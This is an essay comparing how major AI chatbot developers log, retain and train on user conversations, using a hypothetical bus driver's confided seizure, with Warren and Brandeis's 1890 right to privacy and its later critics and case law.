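# Warren and Brandeis's right to privacy and what AI developers may keep from users' conversations

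## What an AI developer keeps from a conversation

People ask AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for help with spreadsheets and essays, and also with illnesses, debts and marriages. The companies behind them therefore receive a good deal that users would hesitate to tell an acquaintance. In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued that the law already let people decide how far their own thoughts were shared with others. How much of that control a chatbot user still has over a message depends first on what the company does with it after it arrives.

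### The path of one message

In a hypothetical case, a bus driver in a small town uses her personal ChatGPT account to write that she had a seizure last month and has not told her employer, and asks whether she has to. OpenAI is the developer, meaning the company that trains the model, and here it also runs the service. It stores her message and ChatGPT's reply in her account history. This stored record is the conversation log.

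The log holds more than her words. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lists what else the company collects: the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information; the internet address, browser and device the message came from; the date and time; the device's general location; and any files, images or recordings the user attached. A seizure and a job would mean little in an anonymous note, but the log stores them with a name.

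Software then checks the message. OpenAI states in the same policy that it monitors content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Anthropic states in *How long do you store my data?* that when its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the scores the software assigned to it for up to seven. The same limits presumably apply to chats flagged by mistake, since the rule covers whatever the software flags.

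People may read the message too. OpenAI lists four purposes for which its staff and outside contractors may open a user's chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault in the product, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. A user who has refused training blocks only the last of these. The company says it limits access to authorised personnel and logs every instance. It also sends selected portions of chats to contractors, who label or grade the text so that engineers can use it, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review. That advice is of little use to the driver, because the question itself is sensitive.

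Reviewers can see quite personal information. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe a *Business Insider* report in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely had access to details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the contractors shared with them.

The service may also save a "memory", a note about the user that it keeps for later conversations. For the driver it might read "has had a seizure; drives a bus". The software gives the model these notes at the start of later conversations so that its replies can take account of them, but the model itself does not change. King and colleagues found that OpenAI and Microsoft had both switched this feature on by default. Microsoft's Copilot kept "key details you share, such as your name, interests, and goals". A memory can also be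 used more widely than the user expects. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT may draw on memories when it words a web search, which goes to an outside provider. In Europe, OpenAI may use past chats to choose ads for users of its Free and Go plans who consent to personalised advertising.

Memory and training have separate settings, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so switching off memory does not change whether a user's conversations are used for training. If the driver's settings allow training, OpenAI prepares a copy of her conversation for that purpose. In a guide to its privacy practices, OpenAI (2025) says it first separates conversations from accounts and filters out identifying information. It also runs its own tool, Privacy Filter, over training data to mask names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. Anthropic describes a similar process in *How Do You Use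 Personal Data in Model Training?* It removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

This is usually called de-identification, and it lowers the risk to the user without removing it. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises to remove personal identifiers from its training sets "wherever possible", and it designed Privacy Filter to preserve the context that makes a text useful. In the driver's case, that context identifies her, because few women in a small town drive buses, and fewer had a seizure last month and hid it from their employer. More generally, King and colleagues write that a chat without names or numbers may still reveal enough to identify the writer, and they think it debatable whether anyone can fully anonymise chat data.

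The de-identified copy joins a training set, the collection of texts from which a developer builds or improves a model. Software converts each text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The model itself consists of a very large number of weights, which are numbers that determine what text it produces in response to any input. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. It repeats this for an enormous number of passages. The driver's conversation changes the weights by a tiny amount, and its effect mixes with that of every other text.

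Developers also use conversations for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect judgements on which of a model's replies are better and adjust its weights to make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI gets some of these judgements from paid trainers and its own employees, and some from users whose settings permit it.

King and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models memorised personal data and reproduced it, sometimes by accident and sometimes because an attacker extracted it. Anthropic correctly stresses that a finished model does not store text like a database and cannot look anything up in its training data, but nobody can assume that the weights hold nothing recognisable.

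A single message can therefore end up in the log, the memory, the training set and the weights. The driver can view and delete the copies in the log and the memory from her account. She cannot see the copy in the training set, which no longer carries her account details. The weights contain no separate record of the message that anyone could show her.

### What the developers' policies state

In 2025, King and colleagues at Stanford University studied how six American companies handle users' conversations: Amazon (whose chatbot is Nova), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety, and by some estimates they account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. For each company, the group started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account to collect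 the documents a new user would see.

This gave them 28 documents. They read and coded these by hand, using categories mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest American state privacy law, with some from European law and some they created for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding. They did not use language models to code the documents because they did not trust them to be accurate enough.

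Their main finding is that all six companies appear to train on their users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention AI training, and the group relied on a notice in the Nova interface, which told users that the company might review and retain their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The group's own comparison table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Some of the other companies wrote only that they *may* use chats for training, and the group read "may" as "do" unless a company had ruled the practice out. This reading is sensible given how lawyers draft such documents, but it is still an inference.

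On ways to refuse, the group found clear opt-outs at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and none at Meta. Google is a muddle in the paper, which groups it with Meta in the text and credits it with an opt-out in the table. (Google does offer one now.)

The six companies differed a good deal in how long they kept records and in what form. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. The other three deleted most chats after a period, but all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Meta did not commit to a specific period and wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", or to meet legal obligations and protect its own or others' interests.

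Developers also trained models on personal material from outside chats. Microsoft listed data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and users' interactions with its ads. Meta listed posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but excluded private messages. Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they might train on files that users attach to chats, while Microsoft excluded the contents of those files. Only Microsoft listed the personal details it removes from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers, device identifiers and addresses. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they de-identify personal data before training on it.

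The differences were widest over children. Anthropic accepted no users under eighteen, although it did not check anyone's age. Microsoft accepted teenagers and did not train on their data. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if those users had agreed, and in May 2025 it opened Gemini to children under thirteen as well. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI admitted users from thirteen and did not mention any different treatment, from which the group concluded that they probably train on teenagers' chats as they do on adults'. (For Amazon, the paper's table contradicts its text and records no accounts for that age group.)

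The findings on children show the limits of this kind of study. King and colleagues read companies' documents but did not inspect their servers or training sets. A company may do less than its documents allow, or more than they disclose. Silence in a policy is especially hard to interpret. The group took it as a sign that developers were training on teenagers' chats, yet allowed that some developers might be removing personal details from chats, as Microsoft does, without mentioning it. They also rarely found the answers in one place. For OpenAI, they needed the main policy, a data-processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. Several companies changed their terms during the study.

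### Defaults and retention at the end of 2026

The terms have since changed, but the general pattern has held. An opt-in arrangement lets a company use the data only after the user agrees, while an opt-out arrangement lets it do so until the user refuses. According to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a comparison on a French technology site, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and xAI's chatbot Grok all use conversations by default, with separate privacy settings for each. Meta's rules vary by country, and users in the European Union can object. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026), published the same week by the American broadcaster Scripps News, reported that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

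On personal accounts with OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default. A user can turn it off and keep the chat history. Voice conversations have a separate control, and so does the additional material that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, collects from the environment in which it works. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also listed a separate control for Sora, its video generator. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, the whole conversation may be used for training. In sessions under Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for more sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on content even with the setting off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also opt out, but the choice applies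 only in that browser.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the company and its observers describe the same policy change in opposite terms. Until late summer 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. On 28 August, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company was giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* uses similar language. It lists users who "choose to allow" training and, separately, those who allow it by "otherwise explicitly opting in". The word "otherwise" implies that the first group has also opted in.

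Outsiders described the change the other way round. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded it as a move from opt-in to opt-out for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services. The law firm behind Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) advised its clients that anyone who did not want Anthropic to use their chats had to opt out. King and colleagues coded Claude as training by default, though a footnote in their paper also confuses the terms, describing the change as a move from opt-out to opt-in.

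Existing users saw a pop-up window. Tech2Geek, a how-to site, reported at the time that it was titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" and had a toggle, labelled "Help improve Claude" or something close to it, that was already on. Users who accepted the new terms and left the toggle alone allowed training. New users made the choice when they signed up. Loizos (2025) reported a deadline of 28 September in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, written for *TechCrunch*. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, after which users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

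Anthropic asked every user to choose, which a switch in a settings menu does not do, but it preselected "on". The table below lists the default as on because that is the result for a person who clicks through without changing anything. This doesn't settle whether such a click counts as consent.

When a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google stores a signed-in user's Gemini chats in the user's Google account and can use them to improve its AI models. Google deletes this activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Google stated in May 2026 that when the setting is off, it still uses chats to respond and to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". It also stated that the settings do not govern its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. In March 2025 Google said that it saves chats for 72 hours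 when the setting is off. It also said that it keeps chats that human reviewers have read or annotated for up to three years, separately from the account, even if the user deletes the activity. Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment from June and so a weaker source, also gives the 72-hour and three-year periods.

The table covers the five services whose retention terms are known. The retention entries for Copilot and Meta AI come from King and colleagues' reading of those services' terms in May 2025.

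| Service | Training on consumer chats | How the user refuses | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | "Improve the model for everyone", under Data controls | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| Claude (Anthropic) | On unless the user moves the toggle | "Help improve our AI models", under Privacy | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 30 days after deletion; 2 years if flagged |
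| Gemini (Google) | On by default | Keep Activity | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years after human review |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default | A setting in the product | For a limited time |
| Meta AI (Meta) | On by default, with rules that vary by country | Objection in the EU; no clear route in the US terms of May 2025 | No fixed limit |

The periods in the last column measure different things. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, and a chat that nobody deletes stays indefinitely. Uploaded files can outlast the chat because ChatGPT may save them separately to a library, which the user also has to clear. Anthropic's five years apply to the copy in its training pipelines. In its 2025 announcement, it promised a 30-day period to users who refused training, so users who left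 the training toggle on accepted retention about sixty times as long. Its current retention page mentions 30 days only for conversations that the user deletes. Every company makes exceptions for security and legal reasons, including court orders such as the one OpenAI had to explain to its users during its dispute with the *New York Times*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a mode for users who want the company to keep less of their conversations. OpenAI does not train on a "temporary chat" or draw memories from it, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, the ordinary settings apply. Anthropic does not train on its equivalent, the incognito chat, even when the user has allowed training in general.

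Business customers mostly get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what passes through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to reach its models), unless the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic left its commercial, government and education services out of the 2025 change. King and colleagues object that this creates two tiers of privacy, because organisations get protection by default while individual users must find it and switch it on.

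Excluding a conversation from training does not by itself keep it private, though. If the driver had asked her question through an account that the bus company bought for its staff, OpenAI would by default not have trained on it. But the administrators of a business account can open what its members write, so her employer could have read about her seizure. On a work account with Google, the administrator controls the activity settings, and the employee may not be able to see how long Google keeps the chats.

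## What Warren and Brandeis argued in 1890

An employer who opens the bus driver's chat, or a developer that trains a model on it, uses what she wrote for a purpose she didn't intend. English and American judges had already heard similar complaints about private letters, etchings and portraits by December 1890, when Warren and Brandeis reviewed those cases in the *Harvard Law Review* and argued that they all rested on a single right.

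### The occasion

Warren was the son of a wealthy paper manufacturer and belonged to Boston society. Brandeis, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, was the son of Jewish immigrants from Bohemia who had settled in Kentucky and fallen on harder times. Brandeis finished first and Warren second in their class at Harvard Law School, and they practised together in Boston for ten years. *The Invention of the Right to Privacy* (Glancy, 1979) cites a scholar who credits Brandeis with writing most of the article.

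In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis complained that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded domestic life. Fairly cheap portable cameras had come onto the market, and photographers no longer needed their subjects to sit for a portrait. Warren and Brandeis thought printed gossip harmed its readers as well as its victims, because it crowded out more serious matters and led people to misjudge what was important.

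For decades, writers repeated a story from William Prosser, the leading American authority on civil wrongs, that Warren had lost his temper over press coverage of his daughter's wedding. The story cannot be true, because Warren had married only seven years before the article appeared and had no daughter old enough to marry. Leebron (1991), in *The Right to Privacy's Place in the Intellectual History of Tort Law*, treats it as discredited and points to two other events of 1890.

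One was a lawsuit by the actress Marion Manola. In June, while she was performing in tights at the Broadway Theatre in New York, her company's manager and a photographer took her picture by flashlight from a box without her consent. The manager wanted it for an advertisement. Manola obtained a temporary injunction, a court order forbidding use of the picture, and nobody appeared in court to oppose making the order permanent.

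In July 1890 the journalist E. L. Godkin wrote in *Scribner's Magazine* that people have a natural right to decide how much the public knows about their thoughts, tastes and family affairs. The only remedy he could suggest was social disgrace for the editors, though he thought horsewhipping them would be somewhat fitting. Brandeis later denied that Godkin had prompted his and Warren's article. In 1905 he recalled that the idea was Warren's and came from Warren's "deep-seated abhorrence of the invasions of social privacy". Still, the article's central claim is close to Godkin's, to which Warren and Brandeis added a legal remedy.

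### From a diary to an inviolate personality

Warren and Brandeis wanted a right that judges could enforce without waiting for a legislature. They therefore had to show that the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case, already protected privacy under other names.

Warren and Brandeis began by describing how the law had grown. At first it gave a remedy only for physical attacks. Judges later allowed claims for the fear of a blow, then for a neighbour's noise and smoke, and then for damage to reputation. The idea of property widened in the same way, from land and cattle to books, trade secrets and trade marks.

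Warren and Brandeis rejected the law of libel and slander as the basis for a complaint about newspapers, though it seemed the natural choice. Libel concerns a person's reputation, and a story can cause great distress without harming it. The common law also did not compensate people for hurt feelings alone.

Warren and Brandeis turned to the law on unpublished writing. The common law, they wrote, ordinarily lets each person decide "to what extent his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions shall be communicated to others". They cited an English judge, Yates, who said in 1769 that a man may publish his sentiments or "commit them only to the sight of his friends". The rule protected a casual letter as fully as a valuable poem. It also let someone who had posted a letter forbid its publication, even though the recipient now owned the paper.

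The common-law right lets an author decide whether to publish at all, and it ends when the work is published. Copyright statutes instead secure the profits of publication and have no value to the author until then.

To show what the common-law right protects, Warren and Brandeis imagined a man who notes in his diary, or in a letter to his son, that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Nobody who obtains the papers, even honestly, may publish them or report in other words that the couple dined apart. A right in the writing alone would cover only the man's words, so the law must be protecting the fact itself, which Warren and Brandeis called "the domestic occurrence".

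Warren and Brandeis relied mainly on *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English case of 1849. Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own pleasure, and Strange had obtained some. The court forbade him to publish copies or a catalogue describing them. Copyright in a set of pictures would not prevent anyone from listing or describing them, so Warren and Brandeis inferred that the judges were protecting something other than copyright. The first judge, Knight Bruce, observed that even a list of a man's unpublished writings might ruin him. On appeal, Lord Cottenham said that "privacy is the right invaded".

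The inference is fair, but both judges said they were protecting property. Lord Cottenham also relied on the separate ground that Strange must have obtained the etchings through a breach of trust.

Warren and Brandeis had further reasons for thinking that "property" was the wrong word. A collector of gems could stop a stranger from publishing a catalogue of them, even though the gems are not a literary work and the catalogue takes none of them away. An author's creditors can seize his furniture but not his unpublished manuscripts, just as they cannot take over his claim against someone who hit him. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the principle was not that "of private property, but that of an inviolate personality".

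Warren and Brandeis also rejected the idea that the law protects letters and drawings as a reward for labour, which would leave out things people merely say or do. They argued that behaving decently in business and at home can take more effort than writing a book, and that a test of deliberate effort would exclude most ordinary letters, which the courts did protect. The same protection should therefore cover thoughts and feelings expressed "in conversation, in attitudes, or in facial expression". Writing something down, they added, makes it easier to prove but creates no greater right. On this reasoning, the driver's question about her seizure would easily qualify for protection, however hastily she typed it.

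### The sitter and the secret snapshot

Judges could also reach the same results by finding that the person who leaked the material had broken a contract or betrayed a confidence. Warren and Brandeis discussed several such cases. The closest parallel to a chatbot is *Pollard v. Photographic Co.*, which an English court decided in 1888.

*A Photographic Case*, an 1889 report in New Zealand's Temuka Leader, describes how Jacques Max, who traded in Rochester as the Photographic Company, took a Mrs Pollard's portrait and later offered copies for sale as a Christmas card. According to a London correspondent whose column is in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, photographers had been claiming for some time that they could sell such copies even when the customer had paid for the sitting and objected to the sale.

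Neither side gave evidence of what Pollard and Max had said to each other, so Mr Justice North presumed an ordinary transaction. He reasoned that a customer who sits for a portrait gives the photographer the power to reproduce her likeness, because he keeps the glass negative and can print from it as often as he likes. She gives him that power only so that he can supply her with prints. A photographer who prints more for himself without her permission is "abusing the power confidentially placed in his hands". North compared him to a clerk who discloses his employer's accounts. He found both a breach of an implied contract and a breach of confidence, and permanently barred Max from selling or exhibiting the picture.

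Warren and Brandeis did not dispute the outcome. But during the hearing, North had asked Pollard's own barrister whether a photographer could exhibit a picture he had taken "on the sly", and the barrister had replied that in such a case there would be no trust and nothing to support a contract. Warren and Brandeis used this gap to argue for a broader right. Contract and confidence might protect a careful person well enough as long as a portrait required a sitting. Now that a camera could photograph people without their knowledge, they argued, the law needed a right that did not depend on any dealings between the parties.

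The camera was Warren and Brandeis's most vivid example of a case that contract and trust could not explain, but they gave others. Someone who opens and reads a letter he never asked for has made no promise and accepted no trust, yet the courts would stop him from publishing it. In an English trade-secrets case of 1820, an employee had secretly copied recipes for veterinary medicines from his master's book, and Lord Eldon forbade him to use or communicate them because he had broken a trust. A stranger who sneaked a look at the book would have broken no trust, but Warren and Brandeis saw no sound reason to treat him better. They concluded that the rights involved must be "rights as against the world".

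This shows that contract and confidence are too narrow to cover every case, but not that they fail where the two parties do deal with each other. Warren and Brandeis conceded that in such cases there "may be no objection" to relying on these doctrines.

### Limits and remedies

Warren and Brandeis closed with six rules about the scope of the right. Four narrow it, and the other two deny the publisher certain defences.

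Warren and Brandeis argued that the right to privacy does not prevent the publication of matters of public or general interest. Reporting that a shy private person has a speech impediment or spells badly would infringe the right, but reporting the same about a candidate for Congress would be acceptable. The right also does not cover statements that libel law already privileged, such as those made in courts and legislatures or those a person makes in conducting his own affairs. They thought the law would probably give no remedy for spoken gossip unless the victim could prove some specific loss, since the injury would usually be trifling.

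Under the fourth rule, which matters most for a chatbot, the right to privacy ends when the individual publishes the facts or consents to their publication. Warren and Brandeis added that communicating something privately, for "a restricted purpose", is not publication. Without that addition the right would be nearly useless, since almost everyone tells somebody their secrets. A woman can therefore describe her seizures to her doctor and keep the right to stop others from publishing what she said.

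The remaining two rules are that neither the truth of a story nor the publisher's lack of malice is a defense, because the wrong lies in depicting a private life at all.

Warren and Brandeis proposed damages, including damages for injured feelings, and an injunction in perhaps "a very limited class of cases". A footnote includes a draft criminal statute by William H. Dunbar, another Boston lawyer. It would have punished anyone who printed a statement about a person's private life in a periodical after that person had asked in writing that no such statement appear, with a maximum of five years in the state prison. Dunbar's bill was what we would now call an opt-out, because the press could print such statements until the person objected. The right that Warren and Brandeis described was closer to an opt-in, because publishing private matter required consent.

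### Applying the argument to a chat

"The Right to Privacy" develops a right against publication. This is much narrower than its sentence about deciding how far one's thoughts "shall be communicated to others", which sounds as if it would cover a contractor who reads a chat to grade the reply. In the diary example, the wrong begins when someone publishes the papers, and a finder could keep them for decades without infringing the right. A developer that keeps the driver's message for five years does not publish it, and neither, in any ordinary sense, does one that trains on it.

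The rule about restricted purposes also protects both the driver and OpenAI. She has not published her secret by typing it into ChatGPT, so she keeps her right. But if OpenAI passes the chat to a few contractors who must keep it confidential, that too is a private communication for a restricted purpose, so OpenAI has not published it either.

The 1890 right would apply more clearly if a model showed a stranger a recognisable passage from her message. OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the passage was true or that nobody meant harm. A court would still have to decide whether showing a text to one other user amounts to publishing it.

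The confidence cases fit the user's situation better. She opened an account and knowingly gave the service her message because she wanted something in return, as Pollard did when she sat for a photograph. Warren and Brandeis set confidence aside to protect people who had never dealt with the photographer, but she dealt with the service directly.

Confidence also reaches conduct that falls short of publication. North said that a person who obtains information in confidential employment may not make "any improper use" of it, and he objected to prints that a photographer makes "for his own use". The 1820 order about the veterinary recipes likewise forbade the employee to use them. These rules come much closer to training than a rule about publishing does. (North's order in *Pollard* itself stopped only sale and exhibition, so his wider remarks went further than the case required.) English courts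 have not forgotten the decision: the case summary *Pollard v Photographic Co* lists a citation in 2003, in the dispute over unauthorised photographs of a celebrity wedding, *Douglas v Hello!*

The comparison has weak points that a developer would press. North implied a term because there was no evidence of an express one, and he asked whether the customer had given authority "either express or implied". Developers have written terms, and those terms mention training. North also accepted that selling prints was no breach when the photographer had asked to take the person's picture and both sides must have expected the prints to go on sale. A free chatbot might resemble that arrangement, with the use of the conversation taking the place of a fee. That would depend on whether both sides expected this use, which is hard to assume of someone who never opened the settings menu. Pollard also suffered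 the shock of seeing her face on a Christmas card, while the driver will probably never notice that her words affected a model's weights.

Much therefore depends on what the "restricted purpose" of a chat is. On the narrowest view, it is to get an answer, which would allow the developer to process the message, store it for as long as the conversation lasts and show it to the user again in her history. On a wider view, it is to run the service, which includes repairing faults and catching abuse. On the widest view, it includes every purpose the developer lists in its terms, such as improving future models, but then the restriction means very little, because the developer both receives the confidence and sets its limits.

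Two of the old cases help to choose between these views. In *Abernethy v. Hutchinson* (1825) a London surgeon sued to stop the *Lancet* from printing his lectures. Lord Eldon held that the students could take down every word in shorthand, but only for their own information, and could not publish the lectures for profit. A developer might claim to be in the students' position, since a model in training also learns from what it receives and does not publish it. But Abernethy gave his lectures to teach his students, whereas the driver did not write to teach anyone about seizures.

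The other case concerns recipients who need to use a letter to protect themselves. In 1841 the American judge Joseph Story held that a person whom a letter-writer had publicly accused could publish only as much of the correspondence as he needed to clear his name. This supports the middle view, that a developer with its own interests in a chat, such as defending its service against fraud, may use the chat as far as those interests require. Training a general model on the chat serves a different interest, which the developer could pursue with other people's text or with the driver's agreement.

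Conversations with AI can raise the same problem as the secret snapshot. Suppose the driver adds that a colleague on the same route has been hiding a heart condition. The colleague has no account, accepted no terms and does not know that the message exists. There is no contract or relationship of confidence between the colleague and OpenAI for a court to enforce, so only a right against the world would help. Warren and Brandeis seem not to have noticed that their own example of a diarist raises this problem. They let a man who records that he did not dine with his wife decide whether the public hears of it, but they do not ask whether his wife has any say.

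### Later readings of the article

Scholars have disagreed about what "inviolate personality" means, and the answer affects what a chatbot user could complain about. Glancy interprets it psychologically, arguing that people's view of themselves changes when strangers learn private things about them, so the right protects the self by giving each person control over information that reflects it. This reading is the closest to the later idea of privacy as control over personal information, which the lawyer Alan Westin made famous.

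Edward Bloustein, a law professor, based the right to privacy on dignity. His 1964 article *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity* answered Prosser, who had divided the case law into four separate wrongs. *Internet, Privacy, and Progressive Halakhah*, an essay in a collection on Jewish law, explains that Prosser's approach bases the wrong of intruding on someone's private life on mental distress, which makes it puzzling that courts compensate people who suffered little of it. Bloustein argued that an intrusion offends a person's dignity whether or not it causes distress. He made a similar argument about advertisers who used people's pictures without asking. Few of those pictures had any market value, he noted, and the victims minded being "used".

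Bloustein's reading comes closer than anything in the article itself to the objection many people have to training. A user whose de-identified chat goes into a training set may suffer no exposure or distress and can still object to being used without a real say in it. But companies use information about people in many ways, from counting shoppers to planning bus routes, and hardly anyone considers every such use an indignity. His reading therefore needs some further test, and the idea of a restricted purpose could supply one.

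Robert Post's *Rereading Warren and Brandeis* (1991) revisits their break with property. Post observed that, apart from its famous passages about the press, their 1890 article is a rather dry account of the rights of unpublished authors and artists. Warren and Brandeis evidently believed that once courts saw that those rights were rooted in personality, they would have to treat them as privacy rights rather than property rights. But a right can express someone's personality and still be for sale. On the conventional account, which Lemley (2019) summarises, an American court recast part of the privacy right as property in 1953, so that celebrities could sell the use of their names and faces.

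Warren and Brandeis were not entirely consistent about property. They rejected it as the basis for privacy, but later wrote that the right of property "in its widest sense" includes the right to an inviolate personality. *Property is Privacy* (2018) builds on that broader sense and reads their article through John Locke's theory of property, which covered much more than goods and land. *Expressive Property in a Digital Age* also reaches a different conclusion than Warren and Brandeis did about the older cases they had found too narrow.

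If a user's conversation with an AI is her property, the terms of service can work as a sale or a licence, and she has little to complain of once she has clicked "accept". If the conversation is instead protected as part of her personality, it is much less clear that she could give it up by accepting a form she did not read.

Harry Kalven, in *Privacy in Tort Law* (1966), doubted that the right was worth having. He valued privacy highly but thought the legal remedy petty. He said Warren and Brandeis relied almost wholly on *Prince Albert v. Strange* and passed over the common law's long reluctance to compensate emotional harm. An Illinois judge had upheld $1,000 in damages for a man whose opponent spat on him in court, and Kalven wrote that their method could turn that case into a general right not to be insulted. He also thought their argument was unfinished, because it did not specify what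 a plaintiff must prove or how to measure damages, and its exceptions were so broad that they might leave little of the rule.

The criticism of the sources is fair, although Warren and Brandeis also cited cases on letters, lectures and trade secrets. Leebron replies that the article looks weak partly because critics have missed its theory of civil wrongs. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had organised the subject around the defendant's conduct. Warren and Brandeis began from the plaintiff's right, which is why they thought malice irrelevant and were willing to compensate injured feelings without further loss. This matters to chatbot users, who can seldom show that training caused them any loss.

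As Glancy points out, Warren and Brandeis also asked for injunctions against newspapers without discussing freedom of the press, and only their exception for matters of public interest gave editors some protection. This is a serious objection to the right they proposed, but it has little force against limits on what a company does with stored chats, because nobody needs to read the driver's question to take part in public life.

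The objection that has lasted is about class. *Louis Brandeis — Wuss or Snob?*, a 2010 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traces the whole doctrine to a rich man's annoyance at reports of his wife's parties. Kalven found "an air of injured gentility" in the prose and joked that only gentlemen would sue. A press association's Media Law Handbook adds that historians have largely discredited the picture of 1880s Boston newspapers as prying scandal sheets, though the association has reasons to welcome that finding.

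Some of this criticism is deserved. Warren and Brandeis did worry about the "ignorant and thoughtless" who read gossip, and Warren's own complaint came from the society pages. But Kalven's joke that a petty grievance had produced a petty right relied on the wedding that never happened. The people in the cases were often not members of high society. Manola worked on the stage, and Pollard was a customer at a photographer's shop in Rochester. A passage that Warren and Brandeis quoted from *Prince Albert* gives the right to an author "famous or obscure, low or high".

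The first American court to clearly recognise the right did so in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). Judge Andrew Jackson Cobb of Georgia upheld a "liberty of privacy" with an argument from natural law and a comparison to slavery. Allen (2012), in *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort*, argues that the comparison helps to explain why the law should treat an invasion of privacy as an injury to freedom and self-determination.

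Feminist critics have a stronger case. Allen and Mack (1990), in *How Privacy Got Its Gender*, argue that the original statement of the right carried the gender bias of its period. Lake (2019) compared three periods of debate about privacy law, from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1970s, and found that men mostly wanted to control information about themselves, while women were mostly concerned with violations of their bodies and dignity. Warren and Brandeis's article fits this pattern. Its typical victim is a husband who keeps a diary, and women usually appear in it as a face or a form in someone else's picture. Women brought the two photography cases that helped the argument, but Warren and Brandeis treated both complaints as claims to a right over publicity, even though an actress photographed in tights against her will had more to object to than publicity.

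## How the right to be let alone became control over personal data

Warren and Brandeis quote a remark Lord Eldon made in 1820 about George III's doctors. If one of them had kept a diary of what he heard and saw, Eldon said, the court would not have let him print it during the king's lifetime. The remark concerns only printing. Someone applying a modern data-protection statute would start well before publication, asking why the doctor needed to write these things down, how long he meant to keep them and what else he planned to do with them. The law took most of a century to move from publication to collection and later use, and American judges had little to do with the change.

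### Prosser's four torts

By 1960 American courts had decided more than 300 privacy cases, and Prosser sorted them into four torts (civil wrongs for which the victim can sue). *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010) lists them as intrusion on a person's seclusion or private affairs; public disclosure of embarrassing private facts; publicity that shows someone in a false light; and appropriation of a person's name or likeness for the defendant's advantage. One case, decided in Kentucky in 1927, involved a man who had put up a sign announcing that a Dr W. R. Morgan owed him $49.67 and that the sign would stay until Morgan paid. The court found a violation of privacy, though Prosser thought the case was really about emotional distress.

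Prosser also drafted the privacy chapter of the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges rely on heavily, and most courts adopted its wording almost word for word. According to Richards and Solove, no new privacy tort has emerged since he died in 1972.

Prosser deliberately left out breach of confidence. His treatise mentions a photographer who publishes a picture he was hired to take and a student who publishes a professor's lectures, which are the facts of *Pollard* and *Abernethy*, but it treats both as separate from privacy. American courts had recognised similar claims, and Nebraska's highest court had held in 1920 that a doctor who wrongfully betrays a patient's confidence may have to pay damages. In Prosser's scheme a disclosure had to reach the public, so telling one employer did not count, even though that is the disclosure that would harm the bus driver with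 the seizure. The victim would need a separate claim based on contract or trust.

Richards and Solove blame Prosser for much of what followed. He distrusted the growth of privacy law and ended his 1960 article by asking "where, if anywhere, we are to call a halt". That is a lot of blame to put on one man's classification, and they concede that the courts chose to adopt it and that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

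The four torts were poorly suited to stored data. In 1975 an Ohio court found that a magazine publisher's sale of its subscriber list to advertisers would not humiliate an ordinary person. In 1995 an Illinois court rejected a claim by American Express cardholders whose names the company had sold to merchants, reasoning that a single name had value only as part of a list and that the company had created this value by sorting and combining the names. An AI developer could make the same argument about a single conversation, which has almost no value until the developer combines it with millions of others. Both courts looked for an injury to one person from one item of data, but databases seldom cause that kind of injury.

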